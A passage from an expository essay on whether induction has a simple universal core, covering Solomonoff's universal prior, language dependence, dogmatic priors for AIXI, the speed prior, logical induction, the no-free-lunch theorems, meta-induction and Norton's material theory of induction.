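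The argument also shows that a predictor with a short program fails on some pattern with a short program, because the program for the sequence that *p* fails to predict is the program for *p* plus a few lines. A computable predictor that can learn every pattern whose program is up to a million bits long needs a program of roughly a million bits itself. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* concludes that "very powerful computable predictors are therefore necessarily complex".

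Solomonoff and Levin's theory offers a possible reply. No program can list exactly the computable forecasters in order to mix them together, because some programs run forever without giving an answer and no general test identifies them. Solomonoff and Levin therefore include the defective programs too. They require only that probabilities be *semi-computable*, meaning that a program can approach them from below with estimates that never fall. Nobody needs to know how far an estimate still has to rise. They also allow the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing.

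A program can list every member of this larger class, and the universal prior M, a mixture of all the members, is also in the class. Putnam's procedure doesn't work on M directly because it would have to wait for an exact value that the estimates may never reach.

Sterkenburg argues that the escape fails because a prediction is a ratio, M(*x*1) / M(*x*), which can go up or down as the estimates of both numbers rise. He proves that the predictions are not even semi-computable. If they were, we could feed the predictor 1s until its estimated probability of another 1 exceeded one half, insert a 0, and keep repeating these two steps. The estimate must eventually exceed one half because a string of 1s is a computable pattern. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each inserted 0 a probability below one half, so it never learns the pattern. This contradicts the assumption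 that it learns all computable patterns.

A computer can still produce estimates of M's predictions that converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, so anyone using them has to decide when to stop calculating. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, no computer can carry out the procedure. Sterkenburg shows that weakening the requirement further doesn't help, and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

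That conclusion holds if "universal" means learning every computable pattern. It is less damaging to the idea that one learner could do well in every subject people care about. To defeat an astronomer in Putnam's way, a comet would have to simulate her method and then do the opposite of what she predicted. Comets, emeralds and mushrooms don't respond to a learner's methods like this, though stock traders and generals do sometimes study their rivals' methods and exploit them.

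### Dependence on the programming language

Solomonoff's rule also needs a programming language, and his defenders rely on the invariance theorem to show that the choice matters little. In symbols, for any two universal computers U and V and every object *x*,

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

Here K_U and K_V are the complexities measured on U and V, and *c* is the length of the longer of the two translators between them. The theorem does not limit the size of *c*.

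*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example. Let *s* be the record of a million coin tosses. An ordinary computer almost certainly has no program for *s* much shorter than a million bits, so it gives *s* a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer prints *s* if its program is a single 0. If the program starts with 1, it ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. This second computer can still run every program, but it gives *s* a probability of more than one half.

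A similar trick can ruin predictions about emeralds. Suppose a computer copies the rest of its program to the output if the program begins with a 0, runs the rest normally if the program begins with a million 1s, and otherwise prints nothing. This computer is universal because it can run any program with a million 1s in front. But half of all random programs begin with a 0 and print random noise, so the hypothesis that emerald colours are as random as coin tosses starts with a weight of one half. All the other hypotheses share a weight of 2^(−1,000,000).

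Each green emerald halves the weight of the coin-toss hypothesis relative to "all emeralds are green", so it takes about a million of them to reverse the initial odds. After 2,700 years of examining one emerald a day, all of them green, a learner would still give the next one a 50% chance of being green, even though Solomonoff's theorems hold for this learner too.

The usual reply is that the constant is finite, so enough data will wash it out. Neth explains the mathematics behind it. Each universal prior gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it, so they all agree about which events have a probability of zero. By a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, this means that their largest disagreement about any event almost surely shrinks to zero as data accumulate. ("Almost surely" allows for exceptions. Sterkenburg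 notes that for every pair of universal priors there are some sequences on which their predictions never come together.)

The reply is convincing when there is a lot of data. If a learner makes ten trillion predictions, a million-bit translator adds at most 0.0000001 bits to its average loss. But Halley had only three appearances of his comet to work with. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that the constants for actual programming languages vary so much that they play a major role in practice. The convergence theorem leaves open how much data is enough, so it does not explain why it was reasonable for Halley to expect the comet to return.

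### When the learner also has to act

Even a small constant can permanently harm a learner that chooses actions. AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, predicts with a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that some universal priors make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy, such as never doing anything.

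Leike and Hutter's proof adds a "hell" hypothesis to the prior, under which the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a given policy, but the agent never gets any reward after its first departure. They give this hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. The result is another universal prior. While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights.

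If rewards range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99% confident in the hell hypothesis, so it expects a reward of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, from departing from the policy. It will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and it will never discover that the hypothesis is false. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. They calculate that the corresponding computer needs at most 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs when ε is 0.01, and for a simple policy the translation in the other direction is also short.

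*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that agents can reduce the problem by exploring more. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability given by its current weight, and acts for a while as though it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent may have to explore so much that it takes actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They accept that prediction works with any universal computer, so the dogmatic prior doesn't undermine Solomonoff's rule as an account of induction alone. It is a serious problem if the rule is also meant to be a core of planning, as the core in Yudkowsky's argument is.

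### The search for a natural computer

The computers in these examples are all obviously contrived. If mathematicians could define what makes a computer natural, they could exclude them. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls finding such a definition the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

Müller tried to measure how natural a computer is by how easily computers imitate each other. In his example, a contrived computer needs only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. He therefore imagined a random walk among computers, in which each random bit of input can turn one computer into another. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each computer in the long run, that share could measure how natural the computer was.

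Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist for the set of all computers. There are endless chains in which each computer is very likely to turn into the next, and the walk can follow one forever. The method works for some smaller sets, but someone has to choose the set, and relabelling all the outputs of any set that works produces another that works equally well. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer will fail, because there is always more than one way to encode the world in bits. Goodman made much the same point with "grue" and "bleen".

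Averaging over all universal computers does not remove the dependence either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that any such average is itself the universal prior of some computer, so choosing how to weight the computers amounts to choosing one of them. Averaging does let a learner shift weight towards computers that predicted earlier data well, and in effect learn a better language, but the learner still has to start with some set of weights.

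A single ordinary programming language might still work for both mushrooms and comets, because the operations it can express briefly, such as arithmetic and repetition, are useful in almost every subject. But programmers designed such languages around operations they had already found useful. The rule "prefer short programs" is incomplete until someone chooses a language, and the invariance theorem doesn't remove the need to choose well.

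### Does the guarantee support Occam's razor?

The universal prior favours short programs, and it learns every computable source. Sterkenburg (2016) argued that Solomonoff's theorems do not show that the prior succeeds because it favours short programs, and so do not justify Occam's razor.

The theorem that a mixture's predictions converge on the true probabilities requires only that every hypothesis have a positive weight. A learner could give half of its initial weight to one absurd hypothesis that takes a million bits to state, divide the rest among the others, and still have the same guarantee.

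Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that this learner is still using Solomonoff's prior, on a suitable computer. They start with any positive weights that a program can approach from below, and give each hypothesis codewords whose combined probability under coin tossing equals its weight. A hypothesis with a weight of 3/8, for example, could get one codeword of 2 bits (probability 1/4) and one of 3 bits (probability 1/8). Their computer reads a codeword and then runs the corresponding hypothesis. Its universal prior is exactly the mixture of hypotheses with the original weights, so every such mixture favours short programs in some language.

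Solomonoff's method generates random programs with a fair coin, but Sterkenburg (2026) points out that other ways of generating them can define the same class of priors. Suppose that each bit of a program has a 90% chance of being 1. A program of twenty 1s then has a probability of about 12%, and a program of two 0s has a probability of 1%, so shorter programs no longer always get more weight. Yet the priors one can construct this way are the same ones that the fair coin produces.

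The convergence therefore comes from including every computable source, whether or not the weights favour simplicity. Sterkenburg (2016) concludes that the method's real assumption is that the source is computable. Using the success of Solomonoff's method to support Occam's razor would be circular, since any set of weights counts as a preference for simplicity once the description language is adjusted to fit it.

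Defenders can still point to the regret bound, which is tighter for hypotheses with more initial weight. They can add that no set of weights that a program can approach from below favours complicated hypotheses across the board, since each hypothesis μ has at most a constant times 2^(−K(μ)). But these points make the razor useful only if the sources we encounter have short programs in the language we happen to use, so the razor depends on evidence about the world that the theorems alone do not supply. The record of physics gives some reason to think that many sources do have such programs.

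### Neth's dilemma

One objection to Solomonoff's rule is that nobody can compute it. Its defenders reply that it is an ideal for practical methods to approximate, and Solomonoff himself called it a "gold standard". For instance, a computer could search for short programs that fit the data, stop after a fixed time and use the best ones it has found. With more time, it would come closer to the ideal.

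Neth argues that relying on computable approximations conflicts with the reply that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. By Putnam's argument, for any computable approximation there is some computable sequence that it never learns and to which it gives probability zero. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences. The convergence theorem then doesn't apply, because it requires both learners to agree on what has probability zero.

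Neth cites a result that Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart published in 2018. If one learner gives a positive probability to something that another considers impossible, the first must also give a positive probability to the two *polarizing*, meaning that the same evidence drives them towards maximal disagreement. An approximation based on an ordinary language and one based on a language that makes "grue" simple might therefore never converge. One could accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible, but this would exclude some computable patterns from the start, which is the kind of assumption that Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid.

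So defenders must either insist on guaranteed convergence and accept an ideal that no computer can follow, or settle for approximations and find a reason to prefer some languages and approximations over others.

In response to Neth's argument, an anonymous referee suggested that a reasoner might hold the universal prior and use approximations only to calculate what it believes, much as people use rounded values of pi. Neth replies that a prior has to show up somehow in what a reasoner represents and does, and it seems plausible that a physical system can only represent and act on a computable one. This reply is less conclusive than the rest of his argument because it depends on what it takes to have a prior, which philosophers dispute.

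Sterkenburg also objects to treating Solomonoff's rule as a gold standard, because for any computable method, someone can design a universal computer on which that method counts as an approximation to the rule. Advice to approximate the rule therefore rules out no computable method until one adds a preferred language and way of approximating. He thinks arguments for these preferences look very much like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

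### Rules for learners with limited computing power

Instead of approximating an uncomputable ideal, one could look for a compact rule that takes the cost of computation into account from the start. In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior*, which penalizes a program for its running time as well as its length. The penalty is roughly

length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

Under the speed prior, doubling a program's running time raises its penalty as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for a billion steps therefore has about the same penalty, 50, as a 40-bit program that runs for a thousand. Unlike the universal prior, the speed prior gives predictions that a computer can calculate.

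Putnam's argument still applies, but it is much weaker because the sequences that defeat such a predictor take a very long time to generate. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* makes the related point that a simple predictor can learn every pattern a computer can generate within a given time, provided the predictor's own running time is unlimited. This restores compactness but sacrifices speed. In 2016 Filan, Leike and Hutter studied a variant of the speed prior that learns any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time (roughly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data). They proved that the predictor itself cannot run in polynomial time.

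*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerns a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematical claims because it has not had time to work them out. For example, it may not know whether some extremely distant digit of pi is a 7. Solomonoff's theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty because it assumes unlimited time to calculate.

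Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The traders are programs that decide in polynomial time how much to buy or sell, and each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30% for one distant digit after another, and the digits showed no pattern, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling, so the price has to approach 10%.

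Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm goes through a list of all possible traders, gives each a limited budget, and sets prices every day so that the traders it has considered cannot make a significant profit as a group. The algorithm is computable, so Putnam's construction applies to it, here as a series of claims, each of which is true exactly when its price that day is below one half. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such claims approach one half. The algorithm never learns which of the claims are true, but no efficient trader can exploit this, because orders must change smoothly with prices.

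A logical inductor sets prices that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit, and its definition takes only a sentence or two. This makes it a better candidate for a core of bounded reasoning than the universal prior. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, its main guarantees are about the long run, and its early prices depend on the order in which it lists the traders, much as Solomonoff's predictions depend on the choice of language.

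### How the universal rule does on the three tests

Solomonoff's rule fits on a page, even with a full description of a simple universal computer. But a short description of a computer does not guarantee that its prior is sensible.

Whether the universal rule is enough depends on the amount of data. With unlimited computing power and a very long record, it needs almost no knowledge of a domain to predict as well as any computable expert. With a short record, its predictions can depend heavily on the language, and no theorem establishes which language is right. Many scientific questions, including Halley's, have to be answered from a short record.

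No computer can run the universal rule, and every computable approximation loses the guarantee that made it universal. Real learners might still succeed across many domains by favouring short explanations in a well-chosen language, but Solomonoff's theorems do not show that they will.

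## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they rule out

Several different theorems share the name "no free lunch", and they rest on different assumptions. People who think each subject needs its own kind of learner often cite them. The usual summary, that all learning algorithms are equally good on average, leaves out those assumptions. If it were true in any sense that mattered, "prefer short explanations" would be no better a rule than "prefer long ones", and induction could not have a simple core.

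### Equal on average

Cullen Schaffer published the best-known theorem in 1994, and David Wolpert published a more general version in 1996. Schaffer's theorem concerns learners that sort cases into two classes, such as "edible" and "poisonous". A *labelling* assigns every possible case to one of the two classes. The learner sees the correct labels of some cases and guesses the rest. According to the theorem, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right when averaged over all possible labellings, with each counted equally.

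Suppose there are only three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, and a forager gets reliable reports on whether A and B are edible. Each kind is either edible or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible labellings. A copying forager guesses that C is like A and B if those two are alike, and guesses "edible" if they differ. A contrary forager always guesses the opposite of the copying forager.

| A | B | C | Copying forager's guess for C | Contrary forager's guess for C |
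|---|---|---|---|---|
| edible | edible | edible | edible (right) | poisonous (wrong) |
| edible | edible | poisonous | edible (wrong) | poisonous (right) |
| edible | poisonous | edible | edible (right) | poisonous (wrong) |
| edible | poisonous | poisonous | edible (wrong) | poisonous (right) |
| poisonous | edible | edible | edible (right) | poisonous (wrong) |
| poisonous | edible | poisonous | edible (wrong) | poisonous (right) |
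| poisonous | poisonous | edible | poisonous (wrong) | edible (right) |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous (right) | edible (wrong) |

Each forager is right about C in four of the eight labellings, and so is anyone else who guesses. For any reports about A and B, two labellings fit, and they differ only on C, so any guess about C is right in one and wrong in the other. The same argument works for any number of kinds, because each labelling can be paired with one that differs only on the unseen kind being guessed.

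Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) state the general version in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. This version allows some cases to be much more common than others, and labels to be partly random, so that a given kind of mushroom might be poisonous 30% of the time. If every such label probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each learner's expected error on unseen cases is still one half.

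The theorem depends on how the guesses are scored. Suppose that the truth is either 0 or 1, that learners guess a number from 0 to 1, and that the penalty is the distance from the truth. A guess of 0.9 then loses 0.1 if the truth is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0, which averages 0.5, and every other guess has the same average. If the penalty is the square of the distance, a guess of 0.5 always loses 0.25, while a guess of 1 loses either 0 or 1 and so averages 0.5. Cautious learners then do better than bold ones on the theorem's average, but only because they don't commit to either answer.

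### Search, and tasks that defeat a given learner

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search. A search algorithm looks for the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest point in a landscape, by measuring one new spot at a time. Averaged over all possible landscapes, every search algorithm does equally well. An algorithm that heads downhill finds low ground no sooner than one that heads uphill, because across all those landscapes the heights already measured don't help predict the next one. Other researchers have since proved a related result about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

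Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, derives the search theorem from a formula that holds for any distribution of problems, uniform or not:

expected performance = Σ P(*f*) × (the algorithm's performance on *f*), summed over all problems *f*

An algorithm's expected performance depends on P(*f*), the probability of meeting each problem *f*, and on how well the algorithm performs on *f*. P(*f*) depends only on the world, and for a given *f*, the second factor depends only on the algorithm. A good algorithm performs well on the problems that are likely to come up, so nobody can tell how good an algorithm is without knowing something about those problems.

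In a 2014 textbook, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved a theorem that does not depend on an average over problems. For every learner, there is a task on which it does badly but another learner does perfectly. More precisely, if a learner sees at most half of the possible cases, some labelling gives it an expected error of at least one quarter across seen and unseen cases together.

The figure of one quarter follows from the averaging theorem. Suppose that all cases are equally common. At least half of them are unseen, and averaged over all labellings the learner gets half of those wrong, so its average error is at least ½ × ½ = ¼. On at least one labelling, then, its error is a quarter or more. The learner that does perfectly on that labelling can be one that ignores the data and always outputs it. The theorem therefore shows only that the task was possible, not that a sensible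 rival would have succeeded. Putnam's diagonal argument has the same form.

### What a uniform average assumes

Critics of the averaging theorem point out that it assumes a world in which nobody can learn anything. If all labellings are equally likely, then

P(unseen case is poisonous | everything seen so far) = P(unseen case is poisonous) = ½

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for the last 1,000 years. Under the uniform assumption, it is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. The theorem's average uses this assumption, and so did the forager who gave equal weight to all 256 rules about mushrooms and could never predict anything beyond the reports. Since the assumption leaves nothing to learn, it is not surprising that all learners do equally well under it.

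Wolpert replies that the uniform average is a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms without assuming anything about which problems will come up, not a claim about the world. He also offers a version of the theorem that averages over all possible distributions P(*f*), most of which are not uniform. If one algorithm beats another under some of these distributions, it does correspondingly worse under the rest.

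In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz answers that averaging over distributions in this way brings back the uniform assumption one level up, and so puts learners back in the world where nothing can be learned. He considers an event with an unknown probability *p*. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the overall probability of the event is the average value of *p*, which is ½, the same as if we had assumed a 50% chance from the start.

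Schurz is right about this, but Wolpert has another argument that does not depend on any average. To defend a learner, one has to say what kind of structure the world has and why this learner suits it. Saying only that the world is not uniform isn't enough, because it could be non-uniform in many ways. For example, if every pattern reversed as soon as someone noticed it, the contrary forager would eat well and the copying forager would be poisoned.

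### A universal prior instead of a uniform one

Lattimore and Hutter introduce structure by replacing the uniform prior over labellings with Solomonoff's, and they prove that some learner then does better than chance.

Their learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of a very large set of cases. If every label it has seen is a 1, it guesses 1 for the remaining cases. Otherwise it always guesses 0 or always guesses 1, whichever has the smaller expected error, so it does no worse than chance. The labelling "all 1s" has a short program, so its weight stays above some fixed level however many cases there are. The program for a labelling whose only exception is among the remaining cases has to specify where the exception is, so that labelling's weight shrinks towards zero as the total grows. The learner therefore does better than chance, on average, when every label it has seen is a 1.

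Lattimore and Hutter themselves call this result "extremely weak". The learner beats 50%, but perhaps only slightly, and they doubt that even the best algorithm would perform well under Solomonoff's prior without good training data. Their example has sixteen cases, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label of each is its first digit. If a learner picks the simplest labelling consistent with its data and has seen only the first eight cases, it will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. If coin tosses had decided which cases it saw, it would very likely have found the right rule. So the learner needs data that represent the cases it will face, as well as a preference for simplicity.

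Wolpert does not dispute the mathematics. He says that work of this kind "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior", which is consistent with his theorems. Lattimore and Hutter would agree that it is an assumption, but they think it works in every interesting domain because it favours structure over randomness without favouring any particular kind of structure. The choice of programming language complicates this claim, especially when there is little data.

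### Why random labels are unlearnable

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all the labellings that dominate the uniform average are incompressible. At most one bit string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. They use this fact to prove a new no-free-lunch theorem by treating a classifier as a way of compressing labels.

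1. A classifier that gives each label a probability can serve as a code for the labels. The code's length in bits is the classifier's total log loss, plus at most 2.
2. Anyone who has the inputs can reconstruct the labels from this code and a description of the classifier *p*, which together take about (total log loss) + K(*p*) + 2 log₂ K(*p*) bits.
3. If the labels are random and there are two classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ no description of *n* labels is shorter than *n* − log₂(1/δ) bits, up to a constant.
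4. Therefore, up to a constant, the total log loss is at least *n* − K(*p*) − 2 log₂ K(*p*) − log₂(1/δ).

Suppose a classifier whose program is 10,000 bits long predicts a million random labels. With δ at about one in a thousand, its total loss is at least a million bits minus about 10,037, or roughly 0.99 bits per label, compared with 1 bit per label for tossing a coin. The limit applies even if someone chose the classifier after seeing all the labels. A classifier could do well only if its program were long enough to contain most of them.

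This limit does not apply to compressible labels. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets and found that most were highly compressible. This is strong evidence that the datasets people collect are very different from the typical dataset in the theorem's average.

### The evidence for structure is itself inductive

Evidence about past datasets supports a conclusion about future ones only if the future resembles the past. Two worlds could have identical records up to today, but in one the patterns continue and in the other all labels become random tomorrow. Every dataset anyone has compressed fits both worlds. Wolpert similarly argues that if two universes have produced exactly the same experimental results, scientists cannot use those results to tell which universe they are in.

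Sterkenburg and Grünwald see the theorems as a precise version of Hume's point that logic cannot guarantee that induction will work, since the theorems show that for any learner there is a possible world in which it fails. Replying that our world is structured is then open to Hume's charge of circularity, because we would have to use induction to justify that claim.

Looking for a method of choosing methods does not help either. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accepts that reasonable assumptions about the problems can remove the force of the original theorems. But it argues that their lesson is broader, because a procedure for deciding which framework to trust is another procedure, and choosing it raises the same question.

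This circularity is a serious obstacle to answering Hume, but defenders of a simple core do not need to answer him. Almost everyone in this dispute already relies on induction, and by inductive standards the evidence that the world has structure is overwhelming. The open question is whether one assumption about that structure is enough for all subjects.

### Justification relative to a model

The theorems seem to conflict with the rest of learning theory, which contains many proofs that some methods are better than others. Wolpert illustrates the conflict with two scientists. The first uses *cross-validation*, which means holding back some of the data, training several methods on the rest and picking the one that best predicts the held-back data. The second does the same but picks the method that predicts worst. By the averaging theorem, the second scientist's choices do as well on average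 as the first's.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of algorithm. A *data-only* algorithm draws conclusions from data alone. A *model-dependent* algorithm also needs a model, a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. The theorems apply to data-only algorithms. Many standard methods are model-dependent, and it makes sense to ask how well they perform with a given model.

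One such method picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the model contains *N* rules and the data consist of *n* cases drawn independently from one source, then

expected error of the chosen rule ≤ error of the best rule in the model + √(ln *N* / 2*n*)

With a million rules and 10,000 cases, the last term is √(13.8 / 20,000), or about 0.026, so the chosen rule's expected error is within 2.6 percentage points of the best rule's, whatever the source. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most errors, gets equally close to the worst rule. A similar bound applies to the two scientists. If the first trains 100 methods on 5,000 cases and chooses among them by testing them on another 5,000, the chosen method's expected error is at most 2.1 points above that of the best of the 100 trained methods. The second scientist's choice is close to the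 worst method.

These guarantees also hold under the uniform average, where both methods are supposed to be equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that counting errors on cases already seen, which Wolpert leaves out, often makes almost no difference, so this choice doesn't generally explain the apparent conflict. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally common and fewer than a million training cases, it changes the error rate by less than about one in a million.

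Under the uniform average, a good method does no better than a bad one because no rule in the model predicts much better than chance. If choosing the best-looking rule and choosing the worst-looking rule both lead to an error of one half, the best and worst rules in the model must have errors close to one half. In the example with a million rules, the best rule's expected error could be no lower than about 47%.

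A standard method is justified relative to its model. If some rule in the model predicts well, the method will probably find one that does nearly as well. The proof doesn't show that the model contains such a rule, so the choice of model needs its own justification, which will usually rest on earlier inductions. The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and therefore that the future resembles the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the theorems do not make Hume's problem any worse, because demanding an absolute justification leads back to that problem.

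They admit that their distinction fits deep learning less well. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so knowing which functions it could learn does little to help predict which one it will learn. Its inductive bias comes largely from the training procedure, and nobody supplies it as a separate input.

### Failure is more common than success

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves results that don't rely on a uniform average and are in some ways stronger than the original theorems. A learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and guesses each digit before it appears. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

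Belot shows that any method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the method's guesses are always right after some finite beginning, such as 0110, those guesses determine the rest of the sequence. Each finite beginning therefore leads to exactly one such sequence, and there are only countably many finite beginnings. The set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, a larger kind of infinity, so the method fails on vastly more sequences than it learns.

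Belot also considers a less strict standard, which lets a learner keep making errors forever as long as the proportion of errors shrinks to zero. Every method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these are still rare in a sense that can be described as a game. Two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a growing sequence, one trying to make the method succeed on the result and the other trying to make it fail. The player who wants it to fail can always win by regularly adding long runs of digits that the method gets wrong.

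Every method also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite guess and succeeds on none of the same sequences. But some methods in this setting are better than others, unlike in the averaging theorem. For any method, there is another that learns everything the first one learns and more, so no method is best. The better method can switch between the first one and a list of extra sequences each time it makes a mistake.

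Belot concludes that adopting a method of learning is making "a bet about what the world is like". The results show that such a bet excludes most of the logically possible sequences. But the sequences found in nature need not be typical. If the ones that astronomers, doctors and foragers meet all belong to the tiny set that one method can learn, that method will work well for them.

### Meta-induction

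Schurz thinks induction can be justified without assuming anything about what the world is like. He proposes *meta-induction*, a rule for using other people's predictions. A meta-inductivist tracks how well each available method has predicted so far and bases her own predictions on the methods with the best records, even if those methods are astrologers'.

Schurz recommends taking a weighted average of the available methods' predictions, with more weight on the more successful methods. Copying only the current leader can fail, because two methods could take turns succeeding and the copier could always be one step behind. The mixtures in Solomonoff's theory work similarly but use a different formula for the weights. Schurz's rule has a small regret in the short run, and in the long run it does as well as the best method available. He argues that it is rational to keep using inductive methods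 because they have had the best record in our world so far.

Schurz reconciles this with the averaging theorem by pointing out that the uniform prior assigns probability zero to the set of all infinite sequences on which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods in the long run. These sequences therefore don't affect the average, but there are uncountably many of them, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance. For the short run, he relies on how success is distributed across worlds. Meta-induction scores highly in regular worlds and avoids heavy losses in irregular ones, and he thinks this justifies its small regret.

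Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the guarantee and says it doesn't contradict his theorems, because they compare each algorithm's average performance in isolation. Meta-induction exploits how the errors of different algorithms are related on the same sequence. Two rules can have equal averages even if the first never does much worse than the second on any sequence, while the second sometimes does far worse than the first.

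But Wolpert denies that this justifies the kind of induction that scientists use. Scientists don't switch theories after every new observation, and they have only a few theories to choose from, so he thinks the guarantee means little in practice. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, points out that people keep inventing new methods, so Schurz needs a notion of optimality that still makes sense as the set of methods grows.

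Meta-induction also fails to be a simple core, mainly because it depends on the available methods. The rule is compact, and a computer can follow it easily, but it is only as good as the methods it draws on. Before Newton and Halley, a meta-inductivist consulting every astronomer in Europe would have had no good forecast of a comet's return. Giving the rule every possible program to choose from would turn it into something very like Solomonoff's method, which no computer can run.

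### One assumption or many

The theorems rule out a learner that needs no assumptions, and they apply to the rule "prefer short explanations" as much as to any other. They do not show that different subjects need different assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a logical slip that the philosopher Elliott Sober attributes to Hume. The slip is to conclude that there is one assumption every induction needs, because every induction needs some assumption. Whether there is such a shared assumption depends on what the real domains of inquiry have in common.

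One assumption can exclude nearly all the labellings that the theorem averages over. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 cases, but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ programs of 900 bits or less. Assuming that the true labelling can be compressed by a tenth therefore excludes all but fewer than 1 in 2⁹⁹ of them. The same assumption could be true of mushrooms, comets and emeralds. This is roughly what Rathmanner and Hutter mean when they say that Solomonoff's method assumes only that there is some structure, without specifying its type.

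Cross-validation suggests another candidate. Wolpert observes that scientists argue about whether to prefer smooth curves or short programs, but not about whether to trust theories that have predicted new data well. He thinks this trust must correspond to some prior over possible worlds, though one that is very hard to express mathematically. If someone could write that prior down, it might be an assumption that all the sciences already share.

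A weak assumption may be true everywhere and still not help much, because the learner needs more data to make up for it. Suppose a learner assumes only that some rule with a program of at most 100 bits predicts well. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ such rules, and by the bound for model-dependent methods it takes about 14,000 cases to guarantee an error within five percentage points of the best rule's. No computer could check all of those rules. An expert who can narrow the candidates to a thousand rules gets the same guarantee from about 1,400 cases, and can check every rule in an instant.

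## The view that inductive skill is many local skills

An expert's advantage comes from knowing facts about the domain. The philosopher John Norton thinks that such facts alone justify inductive inferences, and that there is no universal rule of induction. Some psychologists hold a related view about human judgment, as do some AI researchers about machines.

### Bismuth and wax

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two inferences. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both have the form "some As are B, so all As are B", but chemists accept the first after measuring a few samples, while the second is very weak. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" refers to many different mixtures of hydrocarbons, so we can infer little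 about one piece from another.

Norton says the fact about elements *licenses* the first inference, and that no such fact licenses the second. He thinks every good induction depends on such a fact. Since these facts hold only in particular domains, he concludes that "all induction is local".

His examples include a bold inference by Marie Curie. In 1903 she described the crystals of radium chloride in general terms, although she had at first prepared only a few tenths of a gram of it. Other scientists accepted her description without hesitation. According to Norton, nineteenth-century discoveries about crystals justified the step from her sample to all radium chloride. The rule "some, so all" could not have justified it, because the same rule would let us infer that all radium chloride was in Paris from the fact that some of it was.

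Norton thinks every general rule for separating cases like bismuth from cases like wax is either too vague to use or precise enough to fail somewhere. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill proposed the principle that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and admitted that "the only difficulty is, to find what description". Another rule is to generalize only about uniform classes, but Norton answers that unless we mention chemistry, "uniform" can only mean "such that the rule works". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggested generalizing only about natural kinds, which would include green things and exclude grue ones. But scientists find out which kinds are natural by developing theories about the domain.

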